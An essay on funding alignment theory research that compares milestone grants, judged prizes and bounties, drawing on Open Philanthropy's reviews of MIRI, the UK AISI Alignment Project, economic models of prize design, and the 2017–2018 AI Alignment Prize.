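# Prizes and open-problem bounties as alternatives to milestone grants in alignment theory

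## What milestone grants, prizes and bounties pay for

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers produce definitions, theorems, counterexamples, proposed algorithms and, less often, working software. A typical question is whether a person with little time can check the answers of a much more capable system, and under which assumptions honesty would be that system's best strategy. Funders have mostly paid for this work through grants, as they do for other science. Since 2017, some have also offered prizes and bounties, which pay for a result after someone has produced it. Their main attraction is that a funder who cannot tell which research program will succeed may still be able to recognise a solved problem. But someone has to choose the problem in advance and check the answer, and these tasks are not easy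 in alignment theory.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that seeks a mathematics of agents, their goals and their models of the world. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. One problem in the field, logical uncertainty, is to find rules for guessing whether a statement is true when the answer follows from what a reasoner knows but the reasoner has not worked it out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about such statements, so an ideal reasoner would have to know every digit of π. A real reasoner that has not computed the trillionth digit should consider a 5 as likely as a 3. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, argued that any general AI will have to reason with limited powers of deduction, and doubted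 that people could make such reasoning reliable without a theory of it. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, did not expect practical AI systems to run on logic, which was just the simplest setting for toy models.

A theorem of that kind is still a long way from a safer AI system. In an email that Soares reprinted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, described the stages of progress on one problem, the off switch. First, people joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Then somebody realises that "utility indifference", a way of making the system not care whether anyone presses the switch, is an open problem. Next, somebody solves it for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. Experiments mostly help at the last stage. A funder who wants to pay for the earlier stages has to rely on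 expert opinion, but when the funder Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate MIRI in 2016, it found relatively few people with the right background to do it.

Yudkowsky also warned that techniques that end up in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that existing experts who have not spent years on the problem will think them obvious. He may well be right, but this makes reviews harder for a funder to interpret, because bad work also fails to impress reviewers.

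### How the money moves

A milestone grant is money that a funder promises to a named researcher or team and pays in stages, as it judges each agreed step complete. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published the standard agreement for its alignment grants, which shows how this works.

The applicant submits a proposal with a problem, a method, a budget and a list of dated deliverables. If the funder accepts it, the two sides write the deliverables into a contract. In the DSIT template, one table lists each milestone with the measure for judging it, and another lists each monthly instalment with the work due that month. The researcher's institution does the work, pays for it and submits a claim. Once officials are satisfied that the work took place, the department pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Reviews are also monthly. After a review, the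 department can let the project continue, change the sum, rewrite the measures, require remedial work, take back unspent money or end the grant.

An exit criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a funder stops paying for a line of work. A precise one would be "no proof of the main lemma by March". The condition in the DSIT agreement is less precise and depends on the department's judgement. A recipient defaults if it fails, "in the Authority's opinion", to make satisfactory progress, where the Authority is the department. The department can then suspend payment, cut the total, reclaim some or all of what it has already paid, or terminate the agreement, but it must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem that can be fixed. Either side can also end the agreement on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason.

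A funder offering a prize announces a sum for the best entry, or a good enough one, and pays nobody until the entries are in. A bounty is a prize for whoever solves one stated problem. For example, a funder might offer £10,000 for a proof of a conjecture or for a counterexample, a case in which the conjecture fails. In a judged award, a panel picks the winners on its opinion of their quality, and there is no test that an outsider could apply to get the same answer. Essay competitions are judged awards, as was the 2022 prize for ideas on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe), where the organisers decided which proposals deserved money.

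Economists call payment for effort "push funding" and payment for results "pull funding", and have modeled when each works better. In alignment theory, the most important difference between them is what the funder has to know and when.

### Four judgments

A funder of research may have to decide which problem matters, who can solve it, whether partial progress deserves more money, and whether a result solves the stated problem. Milestone grants, prizes and bounties all require at least one of these decisions, but at different points in the funding process.

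| Judgment | Milestone grant | Judged award | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem matters | Before the grant; open to revision at reviews | A broad topic beforehand; the panel weighs importance again when it reads entries | Beforehand, and in exact terms |
| Who can solve it | Before the grant | Not needed | Not needed |
| Whether partial progress deserves more money | At every review | When the panel ranks unfinished ideas | Not needed; partial progress earns nothing |
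| Whether a result solves the stated problem | At each milestone, often only as a check on delivery | The panel's opinion of quality stands in for it | Once, and the whole payment depends on it |

A bounty leaves its sponsor with fewer tasks than a grant or prize, since the sponsor doesn't have to assess the solvers or track their progress. But choosing and wording the problem is harder than under a grant, because both have to be right from the start. If a grant holder finds that the agreed problem was badly posed, the funder can change it at the next review. A bounty is a public promise, so when someone submits an answer that meets the wording but misses the point, the sponsor has to pay for something useless or break the promise.

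Ignoring partial progress is also a drawback in a field where much of the progress is partial. Yudkowsky said that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but still counted it as a lot of progress because a student who had met the failed idea knew what needed fixing. A bounty on utility indifference would have paid Armstrong nothing. It would also have paid nothing to whoever first noticed the problem, because nobody can offer a bounty on a problem until someone has noticed it. A panel giving a judged award could have rewarded both people, but the decision would again have depended on opinion.

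Milestone grants can closely resemble bounties. If a funder promises a mathematician £50,000 for proving a lemma, and nothing before then, the grant is in effect a bounty open to one person. As with a public bounty, the funder has to choose the problem and check the proof, but it is also betting on that mathematician. The mathematician knows that no rival can take the money by finishing a week earlier, which may be what makes the work worth starting. The funder gives up the chance of getting the proof from someone it has never heard of who already knows the answer.

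Milestone grants usually pay for costs. Under the DSIT terms, recipients can claim only eligible expenditure, up to a maximum, so a team that proved its lemma in an afternoon could claim roughly an afternoon's costs. If the grant is paid monthly, the team risks only about a month of its own money at a time, unless it has to repay the grant. This arrangement is closer to a conditional salary than to a bounty, and it suits people who cannot afford to work for a year without knowing whether they will be paid.

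### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest of the recent grant programs open to alignment theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body funded by DSIT, launched it in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The first round closed in September 2025. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI's announcement of the results, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding by then was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average project got roughly £450,000.

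Applicants first sent in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget, plus their five most relevant earlier outputs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the criteria as relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and whether the team is likely to deliver, and applications had to meet all of them. Shortlisted applicants worked for some weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped them sharpen the plan. A separate panel then assessed the full application. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says this was to avoid advocacy bias from sponsors who had grown attached to a proposal.

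These are judgments about the problem and the people, and the funders made nearly all of them before any research began. Reviewers rejected about seven in eight applications on the short form, and about three in five of the shortlisted proposals won money. If the institute kept to its published timetable, its reviewers dealt with more than 800 proposals in the week between the deadline and the shortlist.

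The institute had already done some of the work of choosing problems when it published a research agenda. A few of the questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of that agenda, would only need to be stated more precisely to become bounties. One is to find an upper bound on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is to find a computable way of weighing hypotheses that favours simple ones and makes the time needed to find the best plan grow only polynomially with the length of the description. One person could prove either result and another could check the proof. Other questions on the list have no definite endpoint. For instance, the institute would like a map of the distinct phases that training runs pass through, and it is hard to imagine everyone agreeing that the map is complete.

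The winners include projects of this second, open-ended sort. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Ben Van Roy's project, according to Stanford's department of management science and engineering, will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. Partial progress on such a model is hard to identify after three months, and the Alignment Project handles this by counting deliverables. UK AISI accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes, and states no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. An official can easily confirm that a promised paper exists, but experts have to judge whether the model in it is good, and a monthly progress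 report is a poor place to do that.

Two other terms suit theory poorly. The first is project length. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the program in general, which is short for work that may not prove useful for many years. The second is the limit on changing direction. Under the DSIT agreement, the department may alter the funded activities on reasonable notice, but the recipient may not. Theorists frequently change direction, often because they discover that what they promised to prove is false. The recipient then has to report the obstruction and hope for a sympathetic review. If a project cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". A clean counterexample ought to count as a valid reason, but the terms don't guarantee that it will. The DSIT agreement covers only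 the projects the department itself funds, and the other funders may use different contracts.

The program's future is uncertain. When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it promised a new round for the summer of 2026. It later wrote on the program's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, but that it expected to run other academic grants.

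### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

The Alignment Project is too young for anyone to know how good its choices were, but an older case is better documented. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, and set up an unusually thorough review to decide. The money was meant to support the organisation as a whole rather than pay for agreed milestones, but Open Philanthropy still had to judge, as any milestone reviewer does, whether past progress justified more money.

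MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered among its best. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff. Four results dealt with logical uncertainty and the fifth with reflective reasoning, which is how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy gave each of the four written papers to two of its technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The reflection paper had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anybody else with the right background. A result called logical induction had none because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand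 the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had divided the questions between the two groups in an email that Soares reprinted. The outside academics would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning under limited deduction. The advisers would assess how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because any competent specialist can judge whether a theorem is new or hard, but judging whether it matters for AI safety requires a view about the future of AI, which only the advisers had thought about at length.

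Both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the reflection paper as the main exception. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Most did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. However, some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable, and Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

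MIRI had predicted this, whether or not the progress was real. For one paper, "Inductive Coherence", Soares had put 60 percent on a "meh" from the outside reviewers and 20 percent each on "good" and "bad". Soares also thought the format hid what was interesting. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never add up to more than 1. A companion paper gave a method that picks up patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of π. Soares conceded that neither paper was compelling alone. But the simple ways of getting the two properties surprisingly did not work together, and the attempt to combine the properties had led to logical induction, the one result that no outside reviewer saw. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction and replied that it saw no compelling alternative way to find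 out whether the progress was real.

Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000. Its reasons included doubt about its own assessment, the value of having some people work on unusual approaches, credit for MIRI's early writing about the alignment problem, and payment for the time MIRI's staff had put into the review. Even after twelve reviewers and a hundred hours of reading, Open Philanthropy admitted that one could make a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. The grant was nonetheless MIRI's largest to date (MIRI 2016).

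The funder planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". This is a very loose exit criterion, and the funder renewed before the two years were up. After about a year, Open Philanthropy (2017) granted $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. The funder had not previously found such a researcher who was as excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because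 it had by then made more grants in the area. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years, granted in February 2019 on the recommendation of a committee.

I doubt that better review procedures would have helped much, because the pool of qualified people was so small that one more opinion could move millions of dollars.

In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that once it had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, it would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, and that it would like to spend $5 million on them. Prizes might have settled part of the argument over MIRI's own work. If someone had posted a bounty in 2015 for a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respects logic and also learns from patterns, MIRI's researchers would have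 had a strong claim to it a year later, and nobody would have needed to compare them to graduate students. But the advisers' deeper doubt was whether this problem, logical uncertainty, mattered for AI safety at all, and a funder with that doubt would not have posted the bounty.

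## What economics predicts about paying for results

Economists who compare ways of paying for research usually start by asking what funders and researchers each know. Wright (1983) was the first to analyze this question formally, in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, which compares patents, prizes and research contracts. A research contract pays for effort, so a milestone grant is one kind. Nobody can patent a theorem, so only prizes and contracts matter for alignment theory.

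Wright's central result is that prizes do well when researchers know more than the funder about their own chances. People who expect to fail stay away because they would be spending their own time and money, so the funder benefits from their knowledge without having to acquire it. Contracts do well when duplicated effort is costly, because the funder decides how many teams work on a problem. A prize draws in everyone who thinks the problem is worth a try, which can easily be too many. Each entrant's expected winnings include cases where a rival would have solved the problem anyway, and the funder gains nothing from those wins.

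*Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of this literature, adds that none of the mechanisms in Wright's model gives the best possible outcome, and that a funder setting a prize has to know roughly what a solution is worth.

### A worked example

Suppose ten researchers could each attempt a problem at a cost of $50,000 in time and expenses. Two of them each have a 40 percent chance of solving it, and the other eight each have a 2 percent chance. Each researcher succeeds or fails independently and knows their own odds, but the funder cannot tell which two have the better odds.

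If the funder pays all ten, it spends $500,000. The probability that all ten fail is 0.6² × 0.98⁸, or about 31 percent, so the chance of a solution is about 69 percent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the two strong researchers, and the $400,000 paid to the other eight adds about five percentage points.

Suppose the funder instead offers a $160,000 prize, split equally if more than one person succeeds. A weak researcher can expect at most 2 percent of $160,000, or $3,200, and won't spend $50,000 to try for it. A strong researcher who succeeds gets the whole prize if the other strong researcher fails and half if both succeed. Entering is therefore worth 0.4 × (0.6 × $160,000 + 0.4 × $80,000) = $51,200 to each of them, slightly more than the $50,000 cost, so both enter. Together they have a 64 percent chance of solving the problem, and the funder expects to pay 64 percent of $160,000,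 or $102,400.

| What the funder does | Chance of a solution | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all ten | 69% | $500,000 |
| Pays two at random | 19% | $100,000 |
| Offers a $160,000 prize | 64% | $102,400 |
| Offers a $150,000 prize | 40% | $60,000 |
| Pays the two strong researchers, if it can identify them | 64% | $100,000 |
| Pays one strong researcher, then the other only if the first fails | 64% | $80,000 |

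The prize costs only $2,400 more than two grants from a funder who knew exactly whom to pay. But to set the prize, the funder still needs to know what a good researcher's time costs and how hard the problem is for such a person. With a $150,000 prize, a strong researcher facing a strong rival expects only $48,000, so one of them drops out and the chance of a solution falls to 40 percent. Keeping both takes a prize of at least $156,250. Setting the prize too high does less harm than setting it too low, because weak researchers would not enter until it reached about $3.8 million, and any prize below about $780,000 costs less on average than paying everybody.

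The table's last row illustrates Wright's case for contracts. There is a 16 percent chance that both strong researchers succeed, and the second solution is then worth nothing to the funder. A funder who could identify the strong researchers would save money by paying them in turn, but might wait twice as long. But *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that society generally does better with several projects on an important problem, because each one's outcome is uncertain. Duplicate solutions are most likely when similar researchers try similar approaches.

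### Money, risk and bad judges

The example assumes that researchers can spend $50,000 before they receive anything. If one of the two strong researchers can't, the chance of a solution falls to 40 percent, and if neither can, nobody enters. A researcher without the money could look for a backer, but a backer who can't tell the ten apart has the same problem as the funder. A researcher picked at random has a 9.6 percent chance of success, so even a claim on the whole prize would be worth only about $15,000. A former supervisor might know enough to back the right person, but would then be judging researchers in advance, which the funder avoided by offering a prize.

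Risk also discourages researchers from entering. A strong researcher who enters has a 60 percent chance of losing $50,000, in return for an average profit of $1,200, and hardly anyone would take that bet. Suppose each researcher has $100,000 in savings and values money logarithmically, so that losing half of it would be as bad as doubling it would be good. The prize would then have to be about $304,000 to attract both strong researchers, which would nearly double the expected cost, to about $195,000. That is still much cheaper than paying all ten researchers.

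A funder can ease both problems by covering most of the costs up front and offering a smaller prize. Suppose it gives each entrant $45,000 for expenses, leaves them to cover the other $5,000, and offers a $20,000 prize. A strong researcher expects $6,400 from the prize and enters, while a weak one expects less than $400 and stays out. The total expected cost is $102,800, about the same as before, and no researcher risks more than $5,000. But anyone who could keep the $45,000 without doing the work would apply, so the funder has to check that entrants do the work, as it would with an ordinary grant.

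A fallible judge does more damage. Suppose the judge accepts 2 percent of plausible wrong answers, and that writing one costs $1,000. With both strong researchers competing for the $160,000 prize, a wrong answer earns about $2,100 on average, so it is worth submitting. Each wrong answer also lowers the strong researchers' expected winnings, and just three are enough to push those winnings below $50,000 and make one researcher give up. People keep submitting wrong answers until another would be unprofitable, which happens at about 150. By then both strong researchers have left, and there is a 95 percent chance that the judge accepts at least one wrong answer. The funder pays about $153,000 on average and gets nothing in return. This can happen without fraud, since the people writing wrong answers may believe them.

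To rule this out, the error rate multiplied by the prize must be less than the cost of writing a wrong answer. With a $160,000 prize, the judge could accept no more than about 0.6 percent of wrong answers. With a $1 million prize, smaller than some proposed for alignment, the limit would be 0.1 percent. An entry fee would also discourage wrong answers, but strong researchers would have to risk more money.

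### How many people should compete

If a third researcher with a 40 percent chance also entered, each would expect about $41,800 instead of $51,200, and the prize would have to rise to about $191,000 to keep all three. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studied a version of this problem in research tournaments, where contestants compete to produce the most valuable innovation and the winner gets a fixed prize. These tournaments resemble judged awards more than bounties. A sponsor might want one because an ordinary contract is hard to enforce when the sponsor cannot observe how hard researchers work and no court could verify the quality of their results. Taylor found that the sponsor should limit entry, because each contestant puts in less effort as more enter.

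Limiting entry means picking people, which is a problem for a funder who chose a prize to avoid doing so. The field evidence is also more mixed than the theory. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* covers 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better.

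*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for Rethink Priorities, describes two other studies whose results support open entry. Boudreau and colleagues analysed about 10,000 software competitions and found that limiting the number of competitors increased effort but reduced the chance of an exceptionally good solution. For problems with high uncertainty, larger contests did better overall. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific challenges on a platform with more than 12,000 scientists and found that people from outside a problem's field were more likely to solve it.

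A bounty on an alignment problem probably resembles these uncertain cases. The sponsor wants one correct answer, and the average quality of the other entries matters only because someone has to read them. If checking is slow, Taylor's advice to limit entry becomes more attractive, though the model doesn't account for checking time.

### When nobody knows whether the problem is solvable

The strong researchers in the worked example know their odds, but someone working on an open conjecture may not know whether it is true. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) models contests in which the sponsor and the contestants are all unsure whether success is possible. Every failed attempt is a reason to think the problem has no solution, so one contestant's failure discourages the others.

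Economists call the usual bounty a public winner-takes-all contest. The sponsor announces a success immediately and gives the whole prize to the first person who succeeds. In this model, contestants stop when their shared belief that the problem is solvable falls to c/(λw), where c is the cost of effort, λ is the rate of success if a solution exists, and w is the prize. Adding contestants does not change the overall chance of success, because a larger group makes attempts faster but also becomes discouraged faster, and stops after the same total effort.

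A sponsor can sometimes do better by keeping successes secret until the deadline and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeds. To see why, suppose there are two contestants, two rounds and a $40 prize. There is an 80 percent chance that the problem is solvable, each attempt costs $6, and an attempt at a solvable problem succeeds 75 percent of the time.

If both contestants fail in the first round of a public contest, each knows of both failures. Their belief that the problem is solvable drops to 0.8 × 0.25² / (0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2), or 20 percent. The winner of the second round would get $25 on average, allowing for a possible tie, so another attempt is worth 0.2 × 0.75 × $25 = $3.75. Both contestants stop because that is less than the $6 cost of an attempt.

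In the secret contest with sharing, each contestant knows only about their own failure, so they still think there is a 50 percent chance that a solution exists. If one does, the rival has probably found it already, but half the prize is still available. Another attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.75 × (0.75 × $20 + 0.25 × $25), or about $7.97, so both try again. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 75 percent to almost 80 percent, and it can't exceed 80 percent because there is a 20 percent chance that the problem is impossible.

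Neither hiding successes nor sharing the prize helps by itself. If the sponsor hides successes but gives everything to the first solver, a contestant who fails will worry that someone else has already won. If the sponsor shares the prize but announces successes, contestants may spend effort copying an existing solution, while two contestants who have both failed are just as discouraged as before.

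Halac and colleagues show when each design is best among contests that never pay a later solver more than an earlier one. The public winner-takes-all contest is best if λw/2 is less than c, meaning that half the prize would not be worth working for even if a contestant knew a solution existed. Secrecy and equal sharing are best if λw/N is greater than c, where N is the number of contestants, because an equal share is then worth working for even if everybody else has succeeded. In between, the sponsor should share the prize but announce when a certain number of contestants have succeeded.

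Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-round version on 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage, using the figures in the example above, among others. Participants chose between keeping $6 and drawing a poker chip from a bag, where a green chip meant success. When an attempt at a solvable problem had a 75 percent chance of success, people who had failed once under secrecy and sharing tried again about 60 percentage points more often than people in the public winner-takes-all contest did after two failures. When the chance was 25 percent, the theory favoured the public contest, but the two designs did about equally well. Participants also tried again after failing in secret winner-takes-all contests, where the theory predicted they would stop.

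The conditions for secrecy are difficult to meet for hard research problems. If an attempt costs $50,000 and has a 5 percent chance of success even when a solution exists, working for half the prize is worthwhile only if the full prize exceeds $2 million. Small bounties on hard problems should therefore stay public. Secrecy also has a drawback that the model leaves out, which is that other researchers cannot build on a solution until the contest ends.

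Some evidence from other settings counts against sharing prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues report a field experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons, with 184 participants in a software contest worth up to $15,000. In that contest, a winner-takes-all prize produced more novel work than several smaller prizes. But in a study of successive contests, Hofstetter and colleagues found that people who won nothing the first time tried less hard later. A funder that plans to keep offering bounties in a small field has reason to worry about this.

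### What prizes have done in practice

Good evidence on whether prizes cause innovation is scarce. Sponsors announce inducement prizes in advance to encourage work towards a goal. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to measure their effect on innovation. That study, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), covered nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries in the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions for farm technology between 1839 and 1939.

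Prizes and patents could rise together because the society chose technologies that were already popular. Brunt and colleagues addressed this by examining periods when the society rotated its prize categories on a strict schedule. The effects on entry and patent quality were especially large in those periods. In one of their estimates, an additional medal was associated with an 8 percent increase in patents. Inventors switching from other work explained only part of the increase.

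These results support the claim that prizes can produce more useful work, but they provide little evidence about mathematics. Inventors could sell a better plough whether or not it won, and a medal may have helped them sell it. A researcher who proves an obscure theorem has fewer ways to recover the cost of the work.

The same difference affects claims that prizes attract far more private money than they pay out. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million in investment, and Kudymowa and colleagues guess that large prizes typically attract two to ten times their cash value. In the worked example, nobody would spend more than they expected to win, but the spaceflight teams also wanted publicity and had rich sponsors who wanted to be part of a historic event. Kudymowa and colleagues had not checked the investment figures, and they suspected that people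 study unsuccessful prizes less often.

Prestige may matter more than cash. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies and found mixed results, but on balance they thought that medals gave a stronger incentive than cash, and that a prize's size was only weakly related to the innovation it produced. This may not hold for small, little-known bounties. In comments on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author agreed that money could matter more for small, unglamorous prizes, which the review had not covered.

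Prestige is also expensive to create. Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, told McKinsey that a sponsor might expect a $50,000 prize to cost $60,000 or $75,000 a year to run, but that publicity and administration could bring the total to $500,000. Costs like these would eliminate the savings in the worked example.

Prizes for past achievements can also change what scientists work on. In another study that Kudymowa and colleagues discuss, Jin, Ma and Uzzi used data on 405 prizes and about 11,000 topics to compare topics whose researchers won prizes with similar topics whose researchers did not. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40 percent more publications and 37 percent more newcomers than the comparison topics. The method was strong, but more papers do not always mean more progress, and judges may have spotted promising topics before their promise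 showed in the publication record. For a funder trying to build a small field, though, attracting newcomers could be worth more than any one solution.

### The case for long grants

The best-known evidence on grant design concerns how closely funders supervise researchers. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding academic life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives its investigators freedom to experiment and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have short review cycles and predefined deliverables, and are unlikely to be renewed if the researcher fails.

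HHMI chooses very successful scientists, so a simple comparison would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore built a control group of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, weighted it to resemble the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009) reports that the HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, whom the researchers followed until 2006. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the control group, and changes in the direction of their research suggested they were exploring new ideas.

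Weighting cannot remove every difference, since HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that did not appear in a publication record. Prestige could also explain some of the citations. In another study in the Rethink Priorities review, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that scientists' existing articles gained citations when the scientists became HHMI investigators, but the effect was small and brief, so it probably does not account for the whole difference.

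If the result carries over to alignment theory, it counts against milestone grants with monthly reviews, but bounties would not necessarily do better. Like HHMI, a bounty gives researchers complete freedom over their methods, but it pays nothing for failure, however instructive. HHMI can tolerate failure because it chooses people very carefully at the start, and prizes are supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

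### Why grants replaced prizes in science

Prizes were a common way to fund basic research in the eighteenth century. Historians of science have generally said that grants replaced them because grants work better. The economist Robin Hanson argued instead, in *Patterns of Patronage* (1998), that different kinds of patron prefer different kinds of funding, so grants may have spread because the patrons who liked them became more common.

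Hanson tested this by estimating how much eighteenth-century scientific societies relied on prize-like and grant-like funding. Societies whose government patrons were neither autocratic nor local were especially likely to use grant-like funding. Such governments are now the main patrons of basic research, so the pattern is consistent with grants dominating today even if they are no better than prizes. KEI's 2007 summary of a talk by Hanson, *Robin Hanson on “Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science”*, adds a political motive. Outsiders favoured prizes because they wanted a more objective process, while established scientists preferred grants because they could use their influence to get them.

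Prizes are not automatically objective. Hanson (1993), in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*, pointed out that ordinary prizes must either reward specific achievements whose value people can foresee or give judges a lot of discretion, which can hide bias. In alignment theory, bounties require sponsors to foresee which results will be valuable, while judged awards leave room for hidden bias.

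The main reply to Hanson is that as research became more advanced, scientists often needed equipment and staff before they could discover anything, and a prize paid afterwards could not fund these upfront. A New York Times article quoted in Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* called this a good reason for the shift from prizes to grants, alongside the less worthy reason that grants made life easier for officials and scientists. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that no way of funding research is best everywhere, and that comparisons make sense only within a particular creative environment. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) favours grants for early-stage research.

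Hanson's evidence does not rule out this reply, because the governments that preferred grants may also have funded work that needed money up front. The type of patron also can't fully explain the use of grants in alignment theory, since Open Philanthropy, a private funder, chose them for MIRI. Equipment is a weaker reason for up-front funding in alignment theory than in experimental science, but theorists still need a salary, which would account for most of the $50,000 in the worked example.

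Prizes can also become less effective once grants are common. A correspondent in Marginal Revolution's *How has my thinking on prizes vs. grants evolved?* (2020) asked whether the best researchers choose grants and leave prizes to everyone else. In the example, the strong researchers expect a profit of only $1,200 from the $160,000 prize, with a 60 percent chance of winning nothing. A grant that covered their costs and left them $2,000 would be a much better offer. If both took such grants to work on something else, nobody would enter for the prize, and the sponsor might wrongly conclude that the problem was too hard.

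## Judged essay and idea prizes, 2017 to 2023

Good researchers entered the early prizes for alignment theory, but most of the winners already had a salary or a grant for similar work. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from November 2017 to December 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, regular writers on the forum LessWrong, organised it. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in the MIRI review, paid for it.

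Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, as long as the author first published them online between 3 November and 31 December. The organisers said they would judge "subjectively", with Christiano making the final decision, and they offered comments on early entries to help entrants improve them. They received more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, named six winners and raised the prize money to $15,000.

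| Round | Entries | Awards | Total | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $5,000 to Scott Garrabrant, on how optimising a measure goes wrong |
| Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, on sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning |
| Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy, for a research agenda based on learning theory |
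| Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $7,500 each to Alexander Turner, on limiting side effects, and to Abram Demski and Garrabrant, on agents that are part of the world they reason about |

Garrabrant's post listed four ways in which pursuing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. Suppose a city wants good schools and rewards high exam scores. The top school's scores will be partly due to luck. Teachers can raise scores by drilling exam technique without teaching pupils anything else. Scores may track learning in ordinary schools but not in extreme cases, where pupils do nothing except practise old papers. A headteacher who knows about the reward can cheat. An AI system that optimises a stand-in for what people want could go wrong in all four ways.

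Garrabrant's post had been a draft for months, about a fifth written, and Garrabrant thought it would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. A collaborator then helped Garrabrant formalise it, and their paper was out by March 2018. Kosoy later gave a similar account of the winning research agenda. Kosoy usually avoided publishing anything without a non-trivial theorem, but thought the prize suited an essay.

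It was harder to argue that the second round's top award had prompted new work. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave it to a 67-page paper by Everitt and Hutter, and a reader objected that they had obviously been writing it already. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that if the organisers paid only for work that would not otherwise exist, every entrant would have to pretend that the prize had inspired them, and nobody could check. He also wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, so he saw paying someone who would have done the work anyway as no great loss.

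That is a reasonable goal, but it changes what the prize is for. In Wright's model, a prize is useful when it attracts work from people the funder could not have identified. Christiano could have found Garrabrant, Kosoy and Hutter without a contest.

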